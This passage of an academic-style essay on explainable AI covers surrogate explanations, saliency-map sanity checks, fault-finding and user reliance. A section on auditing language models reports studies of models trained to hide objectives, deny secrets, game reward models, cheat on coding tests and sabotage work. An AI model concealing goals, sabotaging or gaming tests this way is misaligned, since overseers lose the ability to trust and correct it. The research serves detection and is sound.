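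He concedes that the signs aren't conclusive, since a plain mistake can also make a model simpler. He also concedes that current methods often disagree with one another and can be manipulated, so successful uses may be rare. He concludes only that explaining one model with another is not objectionable in principle.

### When a falsehood makes a difference

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks whether XAI methods succeed as idealizations, and contrasts the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the country's health institute, RIVM, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The assumption, which was later dropped, made farms look more to blame than they were. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted the comparison people wanted to make.

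Sullivan takes her standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. One way to apply this standard to an AI system is to remove the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. The earlier claim that the debt ratio was the only reason for the loan refusal failed such a test.

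Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations. Her assessment is qualitative, and she knows of no experiment that applies the removal test directly. But she cites a study in which even the best method agreed with the opaque model only about 85 per cent of the time, and another in which researchers hid the most important feature from LIME and SHAP.

Whether a falsehood matters also depends on the purpose. Suppose the lender adopts a new model that subtracts 0.8 for each missed payment only if the debt ratio is above 40 per cent, and is the same as the old formula in every other respect. The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 45 per cent. A surrogate that analysts fit to cases close to this applicant's would reproduce the old formula, which falsely implies that missed payments count at every debt ratio.

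If the applicant wants to dispute the missed payment, this falsehood is harmless, because the surrogate and the model both give a score of 0.3 without that payment. But if the applicant wants to pay off debt and reapply, the surrogate is misleading. Cutting the debt ratio to 40 per cent would be enough, because the penalty no longer applies there and the score rises to 0.6, whereas the surrogate implies that the ratio must fall to about 36.6 per cent.

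### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) thinks, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that people should not have to take this risk when a decision could seriously harm them. She argues any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, we could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and we can't trust it or the model unless we know when it is wrong.

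Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may misdescribe how the model works. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race, and a defendant given it as an explanation could wrongly conclude that race was the reason. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake about COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A campaigner who wants to know how scores differ between groups could still use such a summary.

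Rudin's alternative is a readable model. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates that could replace the whole model, not to a true statement about a single decision. But it exposes a weakness in the comparison with the ideal gas law. Physicists know roughly at what pressures the law becomes inaccurate, whereas an applicant who receives a surrogate's explanation usually doesn't know in which cases the surrogate is inaccurate. When a readable model is just as accurate, as Rudin finds for many problems with data in tables, a lender has little excuse for making applicants rely on a surrogate. Fleisher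 replies that many developers find neural networks much more accurate for tasks such as translation and image recognition. People who use an opaque model for such tasks need some way to check its explanations.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A well-known check comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested several methods of making saliency maps by randomising two things:

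- **The weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time.
- **The labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

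If a map stays the same after either change, it can't be showing what the network learned. Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should. So did the maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Some other methods, such as integrated gradients, had mixed results. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map.

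Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produced images much like some of the saliency maps. The maps looked convincing partly because they traced the outlines of objects, so their appearance was poor evidence that they explained anything.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified these results by showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images used. It repeated the test on specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the simple gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

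Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a good deal, and suggests that they therefore highlight the parts of the image the model actually uses. That inference goes too far, because the test can show only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map may still highlight the wrong regions.

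### Criteria for robust explanations

For most networks, nobody has a correct explanation to compare a method's output with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore propose checking whether explanations are consistent. Their first criterion applies to a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. In slightly simplified notation:

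- if D(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ;
- if D(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′.

Here z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each an input with its output, and X(z) is the method's explanation of z. D measures the distance between cases, and d the distance between explanations. The context determines the four thresholds. Since different cases should sometimes get the same explanation, the second condition may hold only with high probability. Schuster and Boge apply the same two conditions to whole models. The 2018 weight test is an instance of the second condition, because a trained network and a random one should get different explanations. Schuster and Boge say that most saliency maps failed this test, but only two methods clearly failed it in the original experiments.

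The second criterion requires methods that meet the first to agree about the same case or model, but not to agree when the cases or models differ. This last part matters because two edge detectors would agree closely about any photograph, even after someone replaced the network with a random one.

Schuster and Boge require agreement only between methods with the same goal, and they give explaining an individual decision as an example of a goal. That goal is too broad. In the original loan example, the attribution and the counterfactuals both explained one refusal, but they answered different questions, so they rightly differed on how much the missed payment mattered. The criteria work better if we specify the question first. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that consistent explanations can all be wrong. They cite studies in which methods failed the criteria, but nobody has measured how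 often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

### Purposes that need the truth and purposes that don't

Many purposes require some truths about the model, and the purpose determines which ones. Schuster and Boge suggest that a developer looking for a fault needs a more faithful explanation than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. An applicant who wants to contest a loan refusal needs to know which data the model used and whether correcting them would change the result. Fleisher adds that if a lender justifies a refusal by saying that the applicant's income was too low, the low income must really have caused the refusal.

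When a lender advises a refused applicant on reapplying, it can leave out the applicant's age, even if age was the main cause of the refusal, because the applicant can't change it. Sullivan accepts this as long as the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not the reason for its decision. But good advice also requires facts about the world outside the model. For example, telling an applicant to take a better-paid job may backfire if the lender also counts years with the same employer.

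An explanation can achieve other purposes without saying anything true about the model. A false story can make doctors trust a diagnosis or stop applicants from complaining. A pragmatist who judges explanations only by whether they achieve their purpose has no reason to call these stories bad explanations. To rule them out, pragmatists need a further requirement, such as Kim's condition of reasonable accuracy. The purpose can then determine how accurate an explanation must be and about what, but it can't remove the requirement entirely.

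An output can still be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose random highlights looked sensible only when its answer was right, could help people make better decisions. They could reasonably treat senseless highlights as a warning that the answer might be wrong. But the highlights wouldn't explain the answers, and a developer couldn't use them to find out why the model had made a mistake.

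## Explaining to find faults

A developer whose model has made a mistake wants an explanation that helps find the cause. Auditors, who check systems on someone else's behalf, often want the same thing. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic of their question is what the model does, the contrast is what it should do, and the relevant reasons are causes that someone can fix. An explanation succeeds if it helps people find and fix the fault.

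Finding a fault requires comparing what the model does with what it should do, and the model itself can't provide that standard. The lender's formula shows that each missed payment subtracts 0.8 points from an applicant's score, but whether it should subtract that much depends on how often people who miss payments go on to default.

### Faults in data, in training and in use

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by where they arise. The lender could have any of the following:

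- **A fault in the data.** Clerks wrongly recorded many payments as missed, so the model learned the wrong weight for missed payments.
- **A fault in training.** A bug in the code replaced the weight for the debt ratio with a random number.
- **A fault in use.** Someone enters the applicant's income as 40,000 instead of 40. The score rises from −0.5 to 1,997.5 and the lender approves the loan.

Attribution scores would expose the wrongly entered income at once, because income would account for almost the whole score. They would not expose the clerks' errors, because even a perfectly faithful attribution would show the 0.8 points for a missed payment, and that number would not look odd. To find those errors, the developer needs an explanation that traces that number to the training records.

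Debugging requires highly faithful explanations because a developer who believes a false one will repair the wrong thing, and may then assume that the fault is gone. A first suggestion can be less faithful if the developer can test it quickly by changing an input and running the model again, since a wrong suggestion then wastes only a little time.

Debugging also requires checking many cases. One bad output can show that a fault exists but not how far it extends, and some faults appear only with rare inputs. After a repair, the developer has to check that the model still works on other inputs.

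An explanation meant to help find faults needn't be easy for laypeople. A refused applicant needs a short letter, but a developer can read code and spend a week on a long report. Activists who look for a model's errors from outside are less likely to be able to do this.

### Which faults attributions revealed

Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, would reveal them.

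| Fault | How they produced it | What the attribution maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds (data) | They put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | The maps emphasised the background |
| Wrong labels (data) | They swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images | The maps looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Reset weights (training) | They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer | Several methods' maps hardly changed |
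| Unfamiliar images (use) | They gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Some maps looked like those from a model trained on clothes |

The classifier trained on the misleading backgrounds was right 97 per cent of the time on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. To see whether the maps reflected this, Adebayo and colleagues used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for unrelated ones. For every method, the map for a picture with an animal closely resembled the map for the background alone, with scores from 0.78 to 0.98. They also ran a stricter test, comparing the maps with an ideal one that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

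None of the attribution methods detected the wrong labels. The map for a training image when its label was wrong closely matched the map for the same image when its label was right, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. This is probably because an attribution map shows where in a picture the model finds its evidence. A classifier that has learned to call a certain dog a bird still bases its answer on the part of the picture that shows the dog, and the map can't show the mistake because the label isn't part of the picture. Early trials with a method that ranks training examples by their influence looked more promising, as one would expect if the explanation has to come from the data.

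The test with reset weights extended the earlier sanity checks to more methods and gave similar results. With the unfamiliar images, the maps often looked alike even though most methods ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders, so a developer who judged them by eye could be misled.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's answers and attribution maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. They gave a sound model median ratings of 3 or 4, and clearly rejected the models with wrong labels or reset weights, mostly because the answers were wrong and rarely because of the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds was the only one for which most testers said that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture. It was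 also the only faulty model they didn't clearly reject, with median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. People can often see for themselves that a model has named the wrong breed, so testers might depend more on the maps in a field they don't know.

### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew which fault to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

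The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each case they added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. For the networks without the fault, the figure was below 10 per cent.

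The researchers tested attribution maps, rankings of influential training examples, and concept activation, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. When they tested for a signal they knew about, attribution maps and concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly at detecting the blur.

This success is limited, because attribution maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, maps from the simple gradient method scored 0.71 for matching the tag's location when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

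An engineer who doesn't suspect a fault may look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert her, although their measurements are less clear-cut. On the hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods produced maps for the faulty network that were only weakly similar to those for a sound one. But an engineer with only one network can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag.

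Their experiment with 200 people is better evidence. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and didn't tell the other, and everyone rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. These are the median ratings for faulty models:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
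| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| None, only the model's answers | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty models.

This result matters to a pragmatist because the engineer can use concept activation to check whether the network relies on a tag only if she has already thought of the tag. The explanation may be an excellent answer to her question, but her purpose is to decide whether the network is fit for use, and the greatest danger may be a signal that nobody has thought of. Van Fraassen's tests measure an answer against the question asked, so they can't account for a missed signal. Nyrup and Robinson's definition can, because it starts with the engineer's purpose.

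Finding a fault involves suggesting what might be wrong and checking whether the suggestion is right, and a method may be good at only one of these.

### The search for a hidden objective

Adebayo and colleagues studied image classifiers, but developers now have to find faults in language models that can hold a conversation and write software. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The model had learned to seek high scores from the reward model, a program that grades answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique they used was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into features that people can often recognise.

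Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets round this by giving the same task to AI agents, which can start afresh many times. A single agent found the objective in only 13 per cent of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. These rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used this exercise to develop the agents.

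The agents succeeded mainly because of interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. In this case, an explanation led the agent to suspect a fault that nobody had suggested to it.

### Benchmarks that compare the tools

Later studies compare tools on many planted faults. "Black-box" tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while "white-box" tools also read or change what happens inside the model.

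In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Another language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. White-box tools helped the auditor, but black-box tools worked best in all three settings. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it only had to choose between two options, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a tool can answer a question that has been set in advance.

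AuditBench is harder because the auditor doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

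Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Its three best tools, all black-box, used another language model to write many varied prompts and raised the rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. The results for white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

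The results were disappointing partly because agents often failed to use good evidence. Some of the models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that merely reproduced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the investigator, and they expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools.

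The same tool still made a large difference in one case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about regulation. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two of the black-box tools.

A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how well white-box tools revealed the quirk still varied widely with the method. The tools did worse on "student" models that had learned a quirk only by imitating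 another model's answers. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time for the original models and 16.3 per cent for the students.

The best results in that study generally came from comparing the altered model with the original. Developers often have no such reference model for a fault that arose naturally. The engineer with the X-ray network, for example, has no fault-free network to compare it with.

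Covering more cases doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Many minor oddities, which the harmless models also showed, obscured the evidence about the other two. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. An explanation for debugging should therefore cover many cases without letting averages hide the few that reveal a fault.

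### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for faults that had arisen by themselves. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B explains code containing a function, randomNum, that takes two numbers named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gives the range as 2 to 9.

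To find out why, an AI agent edited the prompt and ran Gemma again. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original code, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b". The original names had caused the mistake. This is a counterfactual explanation, and we know that changing the names makes a difference because the agent ran the experiment. An investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

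Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders. A language model read one of Gemma's answers and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change Gemma's behaviour. None of the tools improved these predictions, even when the researchers varied how much the language model could use each tool or when they had another AI system try overnight to improve the set-up. The result was the same with a second target model and with predictors from two other companies.

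The tools' output nearly always included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. One tool, which describes a network's internal activity in ordinary language, produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because they show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of Gemma's mistake, by contrast, was already in the prompt.

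A developer who can edit the prompt and see the result doesn't need to predict it, so the test matters mainly as a warning about cases where no clean experiment is possible. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers also excluded tools that alter a model's internal activity, which may do better, because using them would have been too close to running the experiment.

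Defenders of white-box tools often say that the tools' main value is in suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a white-box tool had suggested one. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour to two older language models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The researchers infer that people investigating a known oddity need help mainly with choosing between hypotheses. However, they tested only four cases, and they knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

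Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that coming up with the right hypothesis was the hard part seems to contradict this, but they set a different task. Gemma's developers already know what went wrong and can ask why, whereas an auditor using AuditBench doesn't yet know what the model does. In van Fraassen's terms, the auditor has no topic, so no why-question has arisen. The auditor needs tools that search widely for strange behaviour. Once someone has found it, experiments that change one thing at a time are better for finding its cause.

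Knowing a cause may not be enough to repair the fault. A programmer who learns that the names mislead Gemma can change them, but Gemma's developers would need to know what in its training made the names so influential, which the experiments on prompts don't show. For the Russian answers, by contrast, the explanation identified which training examples the developers should correct.

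## Explaining so that people rely on a system when they should

A loan officer can't repair the lender's model but has to decide, for each application, whether to follow its advice. A good explanation helps the officer follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. XAI researchers often say they aim to increase people's trust in AI, which is a different goal and not always a desirable one.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

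Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the model. A loan officer may distrust the model but follow it because the bank insists, or trust it and still override it out of habit. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can keep that contract, which might be to predict defaults correctly or not to discriminate by race. People trust the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Someone with nothing to lose isn't trusting the model, so asking people in an experiment whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

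Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the bank buys an expensive system with accurate predictions and an attractive screen. If the officer trusts it because of the screen, the trust is unwarranted, even though the predictions are good. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The officer's trust would stay the same if the predictions got worse, though for now it happens to match what the system can do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust, which matches what the system can do, from warranted trust.

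Trust in a model can be warranted by its reasoning or by its record. An explanation of its reasoning warrants trust only if people understand how the model really reasons and recognise this as a good way to reason. Someone who knows nothing about lending can read a lender's formula and still not know whether to trust it. A record of correct predictions warrants trust as long as its cases resemble the ones to come.

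A good explanation sometimes reduces trust. Jacovi and colleagues say that one aim of XAI is to increase people's distrust of untrustworthy models. They also describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task. If an explanation shows which groups of applicants the model tends to get right, an officer reviewing applications can still follow its advice about those groups and ignore the rest.

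### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Suppose a model advises an officer to approve or refuse each of 100 applications, and its advice is right for 80. The officer decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| Explanation | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 8 | 72 | 76 |
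| Persuasive | 70 | 14 | 84 | 76 |
| Informative | 70 | 4 | 74 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation makes the officer follow the model six more times when it is right and six more times when it is wrong, so the number of correct decisions stays at 76. A bank that measured success by how often officers follow the model would choose this explanation. The informative explanation hardly changes how often the officer follows the model but leads to ten more correct decisions. Appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, is therefore a better goal than trust.

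Judging an explanation only by the accuracy of users' decisions can also mislead. An officer who followed every piece of advice would make 80 correct decisions, more than the officer with no explanation. When a model is better than its users, an explanation can therefore improve their decisions just by making them follow the model's advice more often. If that is its only effect, the bank gains nothing by keeping the officer.

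### Experiments with reviews and apartments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier research. In study after study, explanations had helped people do better, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with an AI's help, compared with 87.0 per cent for the AI alone.

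Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

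On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

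The book reviews were an exception, where the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to be wary of it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on readable models, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The models gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

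People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, although they would have been more accurate if they had simply followed the model. They reported more confidence in the model in the first experiment, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

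The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among participants warned that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

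The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so professionals might behave differently. Still, the two-fact formula was the best display for predicting the model's output but a poor one for noticing the model's mistakes, as a pragmatist would expect.

### Explanations written by language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions after seeing a language model's answer, sometimes with an explanation. When the model's answer was right and cited no sources, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, more often than those who saw only the answer. When the model's answer was wrong, those who saw an explanation were correct only 17.2 per cent of the time, less often than those who didn't. The explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up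 question that might have exposed a mistake.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. People relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower.

People may miss bad reasoning in an explanation when they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer. Participants trusted the model more when they agreed with its verdict, and higher agreement and trust went with finding fewer of the errors. The paper concludes that trust mainly reflected agreement. But missing an error could also lead people to agree, since it leaves them with less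 reason to disagree.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. The lending example shows how appropriate reliance can rise without such an improvement. If an explanation made the officer 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, the officer would gain eight correct decisions on the 80 pieces of right advice and lose two on the 20 pieces of wrong advice.

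### Where explanations helped

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found that people did better with an AI that explained its advice than with no AI, but that the explanations added little benefit beyond the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own, so choosing a better method may matter less than knowing when an explanation can help.

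Adding explanations to an AI's predictions significantly improved doctors' accuracy in one of two studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with an AI's predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also had explanations, counting errors on melanomas and on harmless spots equally. The average gain was significant, but 20 of the dermatologists got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved.

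The difference may be partly due to chance, because a study of 35 people can easily miss a gain of two or three points. But the explanations also differed. An explanation like a dermatologist's can give reasons that another dermatologist can check against the skin, which a saliency map doesn't do.

According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether people can use it to verify the output. For example, a loan officer who learns that the model counted a missed phone bill can call the phone company to confirm it, but one who learns only that payment history contributed −0.4 has nothing to check.

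Explanations also need to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference. The reanalysis shows that the explanations in the second experiment gave people hardly any new information about the right answer. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so highlighting the word "delicious" doesn't help them much.

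In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 laypeople to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance on this task, for which they probably did lack information.

Working conditions also affect reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Even in some of these, clinicians relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. An explanation that clinicians could check is of little use if they don't have time to check it.

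### Explaining why the system deserves reliance

All these experiments tested explanations of individual outputs. Some philosophers and developers think users more often need an explanation of why they should rely on the system at all.

Nyrup and Robinson's usual example is Sepsis Watch. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they developed this tool at Duke University in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. A neural network recalculates each adult patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A nurse phones the emergency physician about each high-risk patient, and the physician decides on treatment. The team didn't try to explain the risk scores, because the cause of sepsis doesn't affect its treatment and experts often disagree about who has it.

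To earn clinicians' trust, the team trained the model on the hospital's own records and compared it with the methods other hospitals used. They presented its failures as well as its successes at staff meetings. For three months before the launch, they ran it silently with a few clinical experts. They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, partly based on drug labels. In it they listed test results and appropriate uses, warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and stated that the model gives no reasons for its scores.

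Nyrup and Robinson use the case to show what users wanted to know. Sendak and colleagues mainly report what the team chose to provide, and they didn't compare the tool with a version that explained its scores. A clinical trial was still measuring the tool's effects when they wrote. Their account shows that a hospital can bring a model that doesn't explain its scores into daily use, but it doesn't show whether explanations would have made a difference.

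Theunissen and Browning call this kind of information an institutional explanation in *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022). Doctors learn from it what the designers were trying to achieve, how they involved medical staff, how well the system works in practice and who will check that it keeps working. Theunissen and Browning compare an accuracy score to a consent form before surgery. The form reassures patients only because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its long training and professional oversight.

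A system that is accurate in the laboratory can still fail in use. Google's system for detecting eye disease in diabetics was about 90 per cent accurate on clear, well-centred photographs, but often failed in clinics, where many photographs were blurred or badly lit. A good record can also go out of date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm to predict which patients would get worse, though no one had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think relying on it may have been defensible at first, when doctors had little else to go on. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, so the original reasons no longer held. An institutional explanation therefore has to include a plan for regular audits.

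From a pragmatist's point of view, Theunissen and Browning have changed what is being explained to suit the purpose. The physician at a new hospital who knew the whole formula for predicting recovery of consciousness still lacked this kind of information. But a company that sells a system has an interest in making it look reliable, so doctors need someone independent to confirm what the company tells them.

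### When a reliable system is wrong about this patient

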